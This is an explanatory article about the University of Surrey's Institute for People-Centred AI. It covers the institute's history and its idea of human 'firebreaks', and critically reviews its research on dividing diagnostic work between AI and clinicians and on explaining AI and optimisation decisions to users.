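# The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI and its research on trustworthy and responsible AI

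## The institute and its meaning of people-centred AI

The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI (PAI) is a research institute at the University of Surrey in Guildford, England. Its members include computer scientists, engineers, lawyers, linguists, epidemiologists and criminologists from across the university. It opened in November 2021. The University of Surrey's *Vision and challenges* sets out the institute's founding premise that "the starting point for AI should be people rather than technology", and the university calls AI built on that premise people-centred AI. Much of the institute's technical research comes from the Centre for Vision, Speech and Signal Processing (CVSSP), which dates from 1987 and works on machines that interpret images, video and sound.

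### History, leadership and money

The institute grew out of AI@Surrey, a network that the university set up in 2018 to connect people working on AI in separate departments. It included more than 30 research groups, from mathematics and computer vision to veterinary science, hospitality and sociology. A month before the institute's launch, Surrey Research Park (2021), the university's business park, presented it as a response to the UK government's National AI Strategy and invited companies to describe the problems they faced. The Duke of Kent, the university's chancellor, hosted a launch reception at St James's Palace, according to the University of Surrey's *Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence*.

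Adrian Hilton, a professor of computer vision, was the institute's founding director and still leads it. The University of Surrey's *People* page listed him as founding director as of 1 December 2026 and named no successor. He also directs CVSSP. Three co-directors serve under him: Sabine Braun, who heads the university's Centre for Translation Studies; Yi-Zhe Song, who runs a computer vision laboratory; and Joaquin Prada, who builds mathematical models of infectious disease. Prada replaced Inga Prokopenko, a co-director since the launch, and the university called Hilton "Director of PAI" when it announced the change.

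The institute's size depends on who is counted. *Artificial Intelligence experts meet to build Surrey as a national hotspot*, a report from the UK's science park association (UKSPA), gives a figure of more than 250 researchers for the new institute, and the university's own figure for the AI@Surrey network is around 300. These are people with a stake in AI anywhere in the university. The institute's staff page lists only 29 academic staff and 20 "principal fellows", whom the institute appoints from other parts of the university. Five people appear on both lists.

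In August 2026, the University of Surrey's job advertisement *Professor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credited the institute with leading "a portfolio of over £100m in grant awards". That is the combined value of awards that normally run for several years and often pay for work in several departments, so it is a poor guide to the institute's own budget. The portfolio includes two doctoral programmes with funding for more than 100 PhD researchers. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity, funds one on digital accessibility. The other is a Centre for Doctoral Training that Surrey runs with Royal Holloway, University of London, to develop AI that gives people better access to television, video, the web and text. The Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI's *CDT for AI in Inclusive Digital Media* (2024) describes up to 80 studentships at the centre, in five annual intakes over eight years. Business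 Surrey reported that the centre is one of 12 sharing £117 million from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder. An even split would give each a little under £10 million.

### What the institute means by "people-centred"

Beyond the phrase about starting points, the university's pages describe people-centred AI in several ways, with different emphases. The vision page puts the needs of "individuals and society" first, while the home page describes AI "augmenting human capabilities". In the University of Surrey's *Make AI part of the answer*, Hilton says that researchers spent years learning how to build AI effectively and that it is now time to lead the research "from the human perspective". David Sampson, then the university's pro-vice-chancellor for research, told the audience at the science park event that the institute would consider how people use a technology and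 who those people are, as well as developing it.

None of this is unique to Surrey. Digital Watch's *Stanford University launches Institute for Human-Centered AI* reports that when Stanford opened its institute in 2019, one of its guiding principles was that AI should augment people, not replace them. Surrey says it differs from other national AI initiatives by combining AI expertise with the knowledge of practitioners in fields such as health and law.

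The university also promises to focus on six "grand challenges", inspired by the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. The clearest list is in a press release about a small networking grant, the University of Surrey's *Surrey named among the first-ever successful applicants* (2022). It does not use the phrase "grand challenges", but it names six areas for the institute's work, and they are very probably the same six:

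- trustworthy and responsible AI
- education, information and entertainment
- health and wellbeing
- the interaction between people and AI
- the society of the future
- sustainability

The items on Surrey's list are fields of study. Unlike the UN goals, they have no numbered targets that could be missed. Hilton came closer to stating challenges at the science park event, where he spoke of things that people lack: fair access to education and trusted information, healthcare for all, and financial inclusion.

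### Trustworthy, responsible and explainable

The first area on the list joins two words that people often use interchangeably, and a third, "explainable", usually appears with them. One example is enough to show how the three differ. Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applicants using its records of past hires, most of whom were men. In the University of Surrey's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, Hilton uses a workforce like this to show that bias arises because an algorithm that learns from the status quo will replicate it.

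The model learns whatever the successful applicants had in common. Deleting the column that records each applicant's sex helps less than one might hope, because some of the same information is in other details, such as an unbroken career, a certain sport or a degree subject that few women took. The model gives those details weight because they predicted who got the job at the company in the past.

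Suppose a woman applies for a job, the model ranks her low, and she asks why. Explainable AI, meaning methods that give people usable reasons for a system's output, might accurately show her that a two-year gap in employment lowered her ranking more than anything else on the form. She can understand the reason and perhaps contest it. But if the gap has no bearing on how well she would do the job, explaining the decision does not make it fair. Hilton treats bias and unexplained decisions as separate problems. To address bias, he says, "we have to consciously design AI systems which are inclusive". His complaint about unexplained decisions is that the customer feeds in a question and the "computer says no".

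Besides giving reasons, trustworthy AI gives people good grounds to rely on it, such as evidence of accuracy, fairness and security. The company would have to show that the model ranks men and women of equal ability alike, which is difficult because its main record of who was able is the same skewed hiring history.

Responsible AI describes how people consider and answer for a system's effects throughout its research, design and use. Somebody at the company chose to train the model on those records. Somebody should be checking its shortlists, and somebody needs the authority to withdraw it and put things right with the applicants it wrongly turned down. A responsible team can still build a model that fails its fairness test, but it looks for the failure and then does not deploy the model.

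### The three parts of the theme

The university's page on trustworthy and responsible AI divides the work into governance, technology and application, and argues that trusted AI needs all three together.

Governance covers law, regulation and ethics. Surrey's politics researchers study automation in the military, the processing of electoral data and the use of AI tools in public policy. Its lawyers study how AI will change legal standards in intellectual property, tax and criminal law. One of their questions, left unanswered on the page, is whether the inventor, the driver or the machine should bear the blame when an automated car crashes.

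Technology covers explainability, uncertainty and bias. The hiring case involved two of these. Uncertainty concerns whether a system can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, which is very important if the system is to pass hard cases to a person.

The application part covers the fields where people encounter the systems, and the page names health, business and entertainment. Its examples include a five-year partnership with the BBC on media that adapts to each user, and software from a Surrey spin-out company meant to detect, in real time, conversations in which adults groom children online.

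The page is old. As of July 2026 it still described *The Reasonable Robot*, a 2020 book by the Surrey law professor Ryan Abbott, as "forthcoming", and it refers to much of the institute's work in the future tense. It is decent evidence of what the founders intended but poor evidence of current work at Surrey.

### Responsibility in public: the Grok commentary

A recent example of the institute's public commentary on the subject came in January 2026, just after Elon Musk's company xAI switched off image generation in its chatbot Grok for most users. The shutdown followed complaints that people were using Grok to make sexualised and violent images of real people. In the University of Surrey's *Grok image shutdown shows why AI innovation cannot outpace responsibility* (2026), Nishanth Sastry, a professor of computer science, argued that the episode exposed a gap between what AI systems can do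 and what their makers should allow them to do.

Sastry argues that the harm was foreseeable. He cites the UK's Online Safety Act, which he says obliges platforms to anticipate risks as well as respond to harm. He concedes that a company can restrict an online service centrally, but that regulators have much less control over a model once a developer has released it for anyone to download, and that disabling one tool will not stop a determined person from building another. He draws comparisons with human cloning and nuclear technology, where societies did set firm legal boundaries.

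This is responsibility in the sense defined above, a duty that begins before release. The case also shows why an institute that puts people first has to decide which people. Those who used Grok to make the images largely got what they wanted, but Sastry wants to protect the people in the pictures, who had no choice in the matter and may never have opened the app.

### Deciding what counts as the institute's work

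It is unclear whether the Grok commentary is the institute's work. The institute includes it in its news list, but the text never mentions the institute. It identifies Sastry as Associate Head of Research and Innovation for Computer Science, and he was not on the institute's staff page in December 2026.

That list is a loose guide. The University of Surrey introduces it as "the latest AI news at Surrey", and it includes a story on a nuclear workforce training scheme and a February 2025 item on the British flower industry. Its oldest entries date from April 2021, seven months before the institute opened. CVSSP has its own news list, and the university puts many of the same stories in both. The overlap is deliberate, since whoever takes the professorship advertised in August 2026 will join CVSSP and also become a core member of PAI.

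The best evidence is therefore the author line of a paper. Researchers who name PAI as an affiliation present the work as partly the institute's. An entry in the news list is weaker evidence, since it shows only that the institute wants readers to associate the work with it. Everything else, including CVSSP papers whose authors do not mention PAI, is best called Surrey research. An affiliation does not show whether the institute paid for the project or whether its ideas about people influenced the design. Absence from the staff page does not show much either, since Gustavo Carneiro is also missing from it, though his cancer-imaging research features in both news lists.

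### Does the definition rule anything out?

Almost any useful AI project helps somebody, so almost any project could claim to put people first. CVSSP's work with the Home Office on "unconstrained" facial recognition, described on the University of Surrey's *Privacy and security* page, is a hard case. The technology should identify a face whatever the lighting, angle or image quality, whereas older systems needed the subject to stand still and look into the camera. The page treats that requirement as a shortcoming, which it is in an airport queue, but it also lets people know they are being scanned. The project qualifies as people-centred if "people" means a public that wants to be safe, but if it means the individuals whose faces the system reads, somebody would have to ask them, and the page doesn't mention doing so.

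Industry is another source of strain. In 2021 the research park appealed to companies in order to "align the research of the Institute with the needs of industry". The university says it also engages with citizens' rights groups, but the seven panellists at the science park event came from a hospital, companies, a local enterprise partnership and the university.

Hilton gave the institute's best account of people-centred AI a month after the launch, in the University of Surrey's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems*. He was responding to a BBC Reith Lecture by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Hilton argues that designers should build in "firebreaks", points at which the machine must check with real people before going on. He rejects the common picture of general-purpose AI as an autonomous system that comes up with ideas and carries out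 whichever it rates best. Because people are flawed too, he wants the firebreaks to challenge them so that they don't just take the easy option. In his example of a robot that helps with childcare, parents would limit how much responsibility it has and oversee the values it teaches, as they would with a private tutor.

Hilton thought this more robust than Russell's own proposal, in which a machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out unsure what they are, and learns about them from human behaviour. Russell also expects such a machine to consult people, because it is unsure what they want. A firebreak does not depend on the machine having a reason to consult them, because the designers build in the stop.

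The definition therefore excludes a system that makes consequential decisions from end to end with no person involved. The hiring model would fail if it sent out rejections on its own. It might pass if a manager approved each one, but a manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is not really checking the decisions. Hilton's demand that the check should challenge the human is meant to prevent this, but he does not explain how to tell whether it has worked. The facial recognition project would probably also pass if an officer looked at each match.

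Taken literally, the original phrase about starting points may be the stricter test. It is a claim about the order of events in a project, and an outsider can often check whether the researchers talked to the people concerned before choosing a method, or chose a method first and then looked for people it might help. The institute has put some money behind the first approach. In *Lecturer in Inclusive Design*, it advertised for someone to teach inclusive design and responsible AI to students at its doctoral centre, and it has since filled the post. The same test would probably exclude much of what is on the institute's news list.

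## Dividing diagnostic decisions between AI and clinicians

Radiologists and pathologists have more images than they have time to read. A classifier, a model that assigns each image to a category, is much faster than a good specialist but often makes more mistakes. Gustavo Carneiro's group at CVSSP studies how to divide the reading between classifiers and specialists.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funder, supported the work through grant EP/Y018036/1, which ran from October 2023 to April 2025. The project aimed to build AI for mammograms that adapts to individual radiologists and is fair and accurate for every group of patients. It also aimed to measure how much the AI improves radiologists' performance and disrupts their workflow. The University of Surrey's *People-centred Medical AI*, an advertisement for a PhD studentship starting in January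 2024, repeats the aims about radiologists and patient groups and lists "AI Institute" as the funding source, so the institute probably paid for some of this research.

### Learning to defer and its two faults

The group's main method is learning to defer, which trains a system to choose whether the AI or a human expert should decide each case. Besides the classifier, the system has a gate, a second model that uses each image to make that choice. Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides without a human. Researchers usually plot accuracy against coverage, because a hospital needs to know how much accuracy it gives up for the specialist time it saves.

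In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) try to fix two practical faults in this approach. The first is that the standard method needs every expert to label every training image, because the gate learns each expert's strengths by comparing their answers with the correct ones. Three pathologists would have to make more than 12,000 readings to label the 4,021 training images in one of the paper's datasets.

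The second fault is that a gate trained only for accuracy sends most of the human work to the most accurate human. Radiologists' pay is usually fixed, so the most accurate radiologist would do more work for the same pay.

Existing ways of controlling the workload worked poorly. Developers could add a penalty to the training objective for missing a target coverage. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a standard set of photographs with a target of 20%, a penalty weight of 1 produced 0% coverage, a weight of 50 produced 100%, and searching between the two did not help. Developers could also rank all the test cases after training by how strongly the gate favours the AI and cut the list at the target coverage, but a hospital cannot do this when its cases arrive one at a time.

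### How the 2025 method works

The method counts the classifier as a decision-maker alongside the M human experts, for a total of M + 1. The training data lacks some experts' labels and doesn't show which decision-maker should have handled each image. The method uses expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between estimating these unknowns (the E-step) and updating the models to fit the estimates (the M-step).

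To estimate missing labels, the method trains a separate neural network to imitate each expert, including their mistakes. In the E-step, this network gives a probability for each label the expert might have chosen, and the algorithm adjusts those probabilities using the true label. The algorithm then calculates how suitable each decision-maker is for the image by multiplying the gate's current preference for that decision-maker by a factor that is high if their label, real or inferred, matches the true label and low otherwise.

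Left alone, these probabilities would favour the strongest expert. So before the M-step, the method imposes a constraint on each decision-maker's average share of the cases:

$$\varepsilon_l \preceq \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{q}(z_i) \preceq \varepsilon_u$$

Here N is the number of training images and $z_i$ is the decision-maker for image i. The term $\tilde{q}(z_i)$ is a list of M + 1 probabilities, one for each decision-maker who might get that image. Averaging these lists over all the images gives each decision-maker's expected share of the work. The lists $\varepsilon_l$ and $\varepsilon_u$ hold the lowest and highest shares allowed, and the curly inequality signs mean that the limits apply to each decision-maker separately. The classifier's limits fix the coverage. The algorithm picks the allocation within these limits that changes the E-step's original probabilities least.

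The M-step then trains the gate to reproduce this allocation from the image alone. It also updates the imitation networks on the real and inferred labels, and the classifier on the true labels. The two steps alternate throughout training. The deployed system keeps only the gate and the classifier, and the real experts replace the imitation networks.

### Three pathologists and a classifier

The clearest test uses images of colon tissue from Chaoyang hospital in China, which three pathologists each labelled as normal, serrated, adenoma or adenocarcinoma. Nguyen and colleagues hid half of each pathologist's training labels and aimed for coverage of 25%, leaving 75% of the images to the pathologists. They ran the system once with no limits on individual pathologists' workloads and once with the remaining 75% split evenly, for a target of 25% each.

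| Decision-maker | Accuracy alone | Share, no limits | Share, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 91% | 16.53% | 26.45% |
| Pathologist 2 | 87% | 12.06% | 23.09% |
| Pathologist 3 | 99% | 46.27% | 26.40% |
| Classifier | 82% | 25.13% | 24.06% |
| **Accuracy of the whole system** | | **97.42%** | **96.35%** |

The gate is clearly useful. Assigning cases at random in the balanced proportions would give an accuracy of about 90%, so most of the remaining gain must come from matching images to people who can read them. But both versions are less accurate than the third pathologist would be alone, although they save that person's time. A quarter of the images also never reach a human, which is hard to reconcile with Hilton's firebreaks.

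Balancing the work lowers accuracy by 1.07 percentage points. Errors rise from about 26 to about 37 per 1,000 images, an increase of about two-fifths. The paper reports a drop of less than one percentage point on this dataset, which is true of its experiment with two pathologists (0.44 points) but not of this one. It also counts all errors equally, although mistaking cancer for normal tissue is much worse for a patient than confusing two kinds of precancerous growth.

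Nguyen and colleagues argue that balancing the workload is worth some loss of accuracy because an overworked expert makes mistakes. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a patient on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. The experiment could not test this argument because it used labels already on file, so the third pathologist was as reliable with 46% of the cases as with 26%. A rough calculation suggests that the argument is at least plausible. The unbalanced system would lose its advantage if the extra load lowered that pathologist's accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points and affected nobody else's. The constraint would also allow a compromise, such as capping the third pathologist at 35% of the cases, but the researchers tested only the two extremes.

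The 99% figure is also problematic because the dataset's "truth" is the majority vote of the same three pathologists. At most one of them can be outvoted on any image, so the accuracies imply that the panel split on roughly 23% of the images and that the third pathologist was in the majority nearly every time. That may well reflect greater skill, but it could also mean that this pathologist tends to agree with one colleague or the other. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

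*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also addresses overwork. Its system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has already read in a session and uses the count when deciding whether to send another. At equal coverage, it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue. However, the experiment used simulated readers. In one setting, their accuracy rises from 90% to 100% as they warm up, then falls towards 70%. The researchers took the shape of these curves from psychology and did not measure any pathologists, so the result shows that planning for fatigue improves accuracy if fatigue behaves as they assume. FALCON also works with one human at a time and does not address how to share work within a team.

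### Missing labels and the press release

The method handled missing labels fairly well. Nguyen and colleagues score each system by the area under its coverage-accuracy curve, which is its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. When the system included two of the Chaoyang pathologists and 70% of their labels were missing, the method scored 88.41, against 87.11 for the best alternative. With no labels missing, all the methods use the same algorithm and score 89.49. On the photographs, where the experts were simulated, the method's score fell from 75.38 with full labels to 71.19 with 70% missing, while the simplest alternative's score fell to 67.68.

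Some scores were higher when labels were missing. On a set of mouse bone images with eight annotators, the method scored 79.58 with all the labels and 83.10 with 70% missing. The researchers attribute this to differences in the annotators' accuracy between the training and test images, which mean that a system relying on whoever was most accurate in training can choose the wrong person. Balancing the workload raised accuracy on this dataset for the same reason, and this is a better-supported argument for balancing than the one about fatigue.

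The University of Surrey publicised the research a year later in a press release, *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The release describes three pathologists classifying colon tissue and says the system "maintained high accuracy" with 70% of annotations missing, while no single pathologist was overwhelmed. No experiment in the paper fits that description. Its colon tissue results with 70% missing are for two pathologists. It includes all three only with 50% missing, the level also used in the workload comparison. The release also mentions tests on "bone disease imaging" but omits that the bones came from six mice.

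### Combining judgements

Deferral makes either the AI or a human responsible for each answer and ignores what the other might have added. Learning to complement trains a system to combine an AI prediction and a human judgement into one decision. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can do both. With three experts, its gate chooses between seven options: the AI alone, any one expert alone, or the AI combined with any one expert. On the mouse bone images, the system's average accuracy was 85.27 with all its options, 84.45 without deferral and 84.05 without combined decisions.

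This system limits the workload only by setting a minimum share for the AI. It places no cap on any individual, so it lacks the protection for the best expert that was one of the 2025 method's two main aims. The paper presents it as a strength that the gate picks out the most accurate pathologist on the Chaoyang images.

### PecMan and fairness between patients

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) addresses fairness to patients, which the EPSRC project also promised, and presents a system called PecMan. Its author line names PAI as well as CVSSP, unlike that of the 2025 paper, so the work is partly the institute's own.

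A medical classifier can be accurate on average and still do badly for one group of patients, often because the training data contained too few of them. PecMan starts by training a shared image network, giving extra weight to difficult images and to groups whose errors differ markedly from those of other groups. It then adds a specialised model for each group, such as one for men and one for women, and trains each only on that group's images. Finally, it trains a gate and a "consolidator", which combines predictions.

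When a new image arrives, the gate scores each specialised model and the clinician between 0 and 1. Those whose scores round up to 1 take part, and the consolidator turns their answers into a diagnosis. The gate uses only the image, so a hospital does not have to supply the patient's sex, age or race, although the developers need that information for training.

One of the paper's examples is a skin lesion on a woman. The gate scored the male model at 0.21, the female model at 0.85 and the clinician at 0.61, which excluded the male model. The female model classified the lesion as benign, while the clinician classified it as malignant. PecMan's final answer was benign, which was correct, but the example also shows that a clinician who takes part in a decision can be overruled.

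When the gate sent half the skin images to the AI, about 30% of those went to the model for the other sex, so the gate is not simply sorting patients by group. These mismatches did little harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group.

Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan on four public datasets using their own benchmark, FairHAI. AUC measures how well a system separates two classes of image, such as cancer and non-cancer. The fairness score is the AUC, lowered when performance differs between groups. The table gives fairness scores averaged over all levels of coverage, where higher is better.

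| Dataset | Images | Groups compared | Accuracy of simulated clinicians | PecMan | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 9,948 skin lesions | Men, women | 98% | 97.21 | 95.61 (FairDi) |
| CMMD | 5,152 mammograms | Up to 55, over 55 | 92%, 98% | 89.70 | 88.63 (LECODU) |
| CheXpert | 222,793 chest X-rays | Men, women | 95% | 93.54 | 92.12 (LECODU) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 chest X-rays | White, non-White | 95% | 92.22 | 91.04 (FIS) |

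PecMan came first on every dataset. On AUC without the fairness adjustment, it led its strongest rival by 1.7 points on the skin images, 0.8 on the mammograms and 1.6 on MIMIC-CXR. FairDi, a fairness method, and LECODU, which defers and complements, are earlier systems from the same group.

These scores are weaker evidence of fairness than they look, because a system can raise its fairness score just by becoming more accurate overall. Subtracting the fairness score from the plain AUC gives the size of the penalty for unequal treatment. LECODU's penalty is 0.16 on the skin images and 0.24 on MIMIC-CXR, while PecMan's is 0.42 and 0.79. PecMan's penalty is smaller only on the mammograms, at 3.21 against 3.49. PecMan seems to lead on the first two datasets because it is more accurate overall, even though its gap between groups is wider than LECODU's.

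The biggest limitation is that the clinicians are simulated. The benchmark generates their diagnoses by flipping the true label at random, at a rate set by the accuracy in the table. A simulated clinician is therefore as likely to miss an obvious cancer as a faint one. Real clinicians and classifiers probably struggle with many of the same images, which makes a second opinion less useful. Random errors remove most of that overlap, so the benchmark is likely to overstate the performance of any system that combines the two. On three of the four datasets, the simulated clinicians are also equally accurate for both groups, so the benchmark leaves out human bias in those cases.

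The paper presents the simulation as a controlled way to compare methods, not as a model of how clinicians behave. Its stated limitations include that dividing patients into two groups ignores people who belong to several groups, and that each additional group requires another model to validate and monitor.

### What rival methods change

Other researchers have questioned whether deferral needs so much training. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) apply conformal prediction to an existing classifier. This statistical technique returns a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. If the set holds a single label, the system accepts it. Otherwise the case usually goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. The method needed up to 91.3% fewer labels from each expert than standard learning to defer,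 and a hospital could add or remove a clinician without retraining. However, it doesn't cap each expert's workload, so an expert who is best at telling apart commonly confused labels could end up with a long queue.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Many systems make experts compete for a single pool of probability during training. One recent version rewards only the top-scoring expert among those who got a case right and lowers the others' scores, which can exclude a specialist who is rarely needed. The paper's alternative separately estimates each expert's chance of being right. Surrey's 2025 gate also makes its experts compete, because its probabilities must add up to one, but it keeps the classifier separate.

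A third problem is staff turnover, since a system trained on one team has no data on how a new member makes decisions. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, built a system that adapts to a new expert from a few examples of that person's decisions. They tested it with ten simulated experts and everyday images such as clothing and traffic signs. *DeferredSeg* (2026) uses medical images and defers individual pixels, for tasks such as outlining a tumour, where a person may need to check only part of the image.

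### Testing in the clinic

None of the Surrey papers reports a prospective test, in which clinicians use the system on new patients and researchers follow the results. In every experiment, the human answers were either recorded earlier or simulated. Nobody has measured how pathologists perform when the AI handles the easy cases and they spend the whole day on hard ones.

The papers also do not measure whether the AI improves radiologists' performance or disrupts their work, although this was the EPSRC project's most people-centred promise. The PecMan team lists evaluation with real clinical readers as future work. Only one of PecMan's four datasets consists of mammograms, and the 2025 paper uses no mammograms. Clinicians had some influence on the research. David Rosewarne, a doctor at the Royal Wolverhampton hospitals, is a co-author of the PecMan paper, and Nguyen and colleagues thank him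 for explaining the radiologist's point of view. Neither paper mentions consulting patients.

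## Explaining AI decisions to the people who use them

Explainable AI often describes accurately how software works without helping the people who use it. In the skin lesion example, the clinician whom PecMan overruled might reasonably ask why. An accurate answer is that the gate selected the female model over the male one, but this contains nothing about the lesion and doesn't help the clinician decide whether to object.

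### The SAGE framework

In *Real-World Efficacy of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using the SAGE Framework*, Mill, Garn and Turner (2024) use a design aid called SAGE to try to avoid the problem. The letters stand for setting, audience, goals and ethics.

The framework centres on the audience, which its developers define as "the immediate recipients of the system-delivered explanation". They use "stakeholders" for people who are affected by the explanation but never deal with the system. For example, if a bank explains its fraud alerts only to its own staff, a customer whose card has stopped working is not part of the audience.

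The setting is whatever affects the audience's ability to use and understand the explanation, such as how quickly they need it. It includes a trade-off between soundness (saying nothing false about the model) and completeness (leaving nothing out). Users of a music recommender may tolerate some unsoundness, but in medicine the framework's developers want explanations to be almost perfectly faithful to the model.

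The goal is to answer the audience's questions in as much detail as they want. A householder may be satisfied to hear that a burglar broke the kitchen window, while an investigator will ask what tool the burglar used. Ethics covers truthfulness, fairness and sustainability, including the carbon footprint of generating explanations, which few other researchers count.

The 2024 study applied SAGE to payment card fraud. Mill, Garn and colleagues had earlier written, in *Opportunities in Real Time Fraud Detection* (2023), that fraud teams now have at least ten times as much card transaction data as before, which strains fixed-rule systems and favours machine learning. Staff can quote a fixed rule to a customer, but they cannot do that with most learned models. The authors listed their address as Surrey Business School, so SAGE is best described as Surrey research.

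Mill and colleagues combined two independent real-world sources into one realistic fraud scenario. They used SAGE to work out what an explanation would need in that scenario, and found gaps in the existing design. Their explanation met the real-world requirements more accurately than established models did, but this is less impressive because they had designed it around those requirements. The evaluation was also "functionally grounded", meaning it scored explanations against formal criteria without having customers or fraud analysts use them.

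In the university's press release, *Are we trusting AI too much?*, Gould (2025) describes the scenario method as a way for developers to "step into the shoes of the end-users". Garn goes further in the same release and calls on developers to work with end-users directly. This matters because, as his own study shows, an explanation can meet every requirement on paper and still not improve anyone's decisions.

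In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), researchers including Ameet Talwalkar and Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University repeated an earlier experiment on online shopping fraud under more realistic conditions and judged the explanations by operational goals. They found no evidence that the popular explanation methods they tested were useful, which contradicted the earlier experiment's findings.

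### One blocked payment

Suppose a bank's model blocks a £640 payment to an electronics shop. The case is invented, but Gould gives a real figure for how rare fraud is in the datasets, at 0.01% of transactions. A million payments would then include 100 frauds. A model that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the genuine payments would also stop about 1,000 honest customers, or ten for every thief. The customer and the analyst who reviews the alert therefore start from very different positions:

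| | Customer | Fraud analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | At the till, on a phone, needs an answer now | At a desk, with a queue of alerts |
| Audience | Knows whether she made the payment | Knows how fraud usually looks |
| Goals | Is my money safe, and how do I pay? | Is this one of the frauds? |
| Ethics | Is the bank treating me fairly? | Can I rely on this explanation? |

The customer and the analyst need such different explanations that each would find the other's nearly useless. A good message to the customer might be that the payment came from a phone she had not used before, and that she can confirm it in the bank's app and try again. The analyst needs the customer's recent transactions, a ranked list of the factors that raised the score, and a rough idea of how often similar alerts turn out to be fraud.

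The customer's version is sound but incomplete. The bank has a decent reason to leave things out, because a full list of warning signs would also help thieves. But if her postcode had also raised the score, and postcodes in that city correlate closely with race, a message that mentioned only the phone would be true but would conceal the part she had most reason to contest. SAGE requires the designer to consider this under ethics, but does not specify how much the bank should disclose.

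Some developers now automatically tailor explanations to different readers. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents a system that writes separate explanations of a medical prediction for clinicians, patients and data scientists. It starts from SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. A language model then checks, among other things, that the text is faithful to the SHAP values, avoids medical advice and suits its audience, and can send a poor draft back.

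### Explaining optimisation software

A fraud model makes a prediction and the bank decides what to do about it, whereas optimisation software chooses the action by finding the best option within fixed limits. Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi of the University of Wollongong wrote a paper for the *Annals of Operations Research* on how to explain those choices. The MaRDI portal's *Wolfgang Garn* page dates it to December 2025.

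They used the Knapsack problem, a textbook exercise in which someone packs the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. For a delivery drone, which also has a limited battery, the problem is:

$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_i \le W, \quad \sum_i b_i x_i \le B, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $v_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the value, weight and battery use of parcel i, and $x_i$ is 1 if the drone takes the parcel and 0 if it does not. W and B are the limits on weight and battery use. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a drone that can carry 5 kg and use 60% of its battery:

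| Parcel | Value | Weight | Battery use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.0 kg | 20% |
| B | 9 | 2.0 kg | 25% |
| C | 12 | 3.5 kg | 15% |
| D | 6 | 1.0 kg | 35% |

The best load for the drone is A and B, worth 19. Adding D would bring the weight to exactly 5 kg, which is allowed, but would use 80% of the charge, which is too much. Leaving out C is harder to explain. It is the most valuable parcel, and calling it "too heavy" would be wrong because it is well under the weight limit on its own. But C with either A or B weighs 5.5 kg, which is over the limit, and C with D is worth only 18.

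The choice is also sensitive to small changes in C's value. If C were worth 14 instead of 12, the software would unload both A and B and send C and D. An operator who knew that C contained medicine might well dispute that value, but only if the explanation showed that the decision depended on it.

Garn and Amirghasemi train machine learning models to solve Knapsack problems. Some of these models are simple enough to read. For the others, the researchers apply explanation methods afterwards and use SAGE to tailor the explanations to their audience. According to the University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions*, the method works alongside existing optimisation software and shows which limits mattered most and which trade-offs ruled options out. One of the university's sample explanations is "too many heavy items were selected". The method can also identify "brittle" decisions,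 like the one about parcel C, before anyone acts on them.

The main risk is that the explanation describes the learned model rather than the software that made the decision. If a model trained on many drone loads learned that heavy parcels usually stay behind, the explanation might give C's weight as the reason for leaving it, which would be plausible but misleading.

The announcement does not report any test of the explanations on people. Its headline says that humans "still don't challenge the AI's choices", but solving Knapsack problems cannot show whether people challenge those choices. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) calls for other disciplines to join this research, partly because mathematically correct information may not be enough to produce well-judged trust.

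### Models that people can read

*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) distinguishes between justifying a solution after it has been found and reaching it by a rule that people can follow. Anyone who has the rule can cite it to explain the result, but a justification written afterwards rarely lets anyone work out the next result.

Surrey's Human-Machine Learning and Reasoning Lab takes the second approach. Its website carries the name "Surrey AI Institute", which links it more closely to the institute than SAGE. Alireza Tamaddoni-Nezhad, who leads the university's research theme on explainable AI, works mainly with models that combine learning with logic and human knowledge. The University of Surrey's *Explainable and Trustworthy AI* lists a £1.1 million EPSRC project, from 2023 to 2026, on people and machines learning together to support safe and legal decisions.

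One of the lab's main techniques is inductive logic programming (ILP). The developer supplies background knowledge, B, as logical statements, along with positive examples that the rules should cover and negative examples that they should not. The program searches for a set of rules, H, that together with B implies every positive example and none of the negative ones. In practice, most systems tolerate a few errors because real data contains mistakes.

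For the blocked payment, such a program might learn the rule "block a payment if it comes from a new device and is over £500". Either the analyst or the customer could read that rule and point out that people often buy expensive things just after getting a new phone. A specialist could also add knowledge to B before training. Dany Varghese, who also works on these methods, describes generating readable rules from only a few examples (University of Surrey, *Dr Dany Varghese FHEA*), which would be useful where data is scarce, as with rare diseases.

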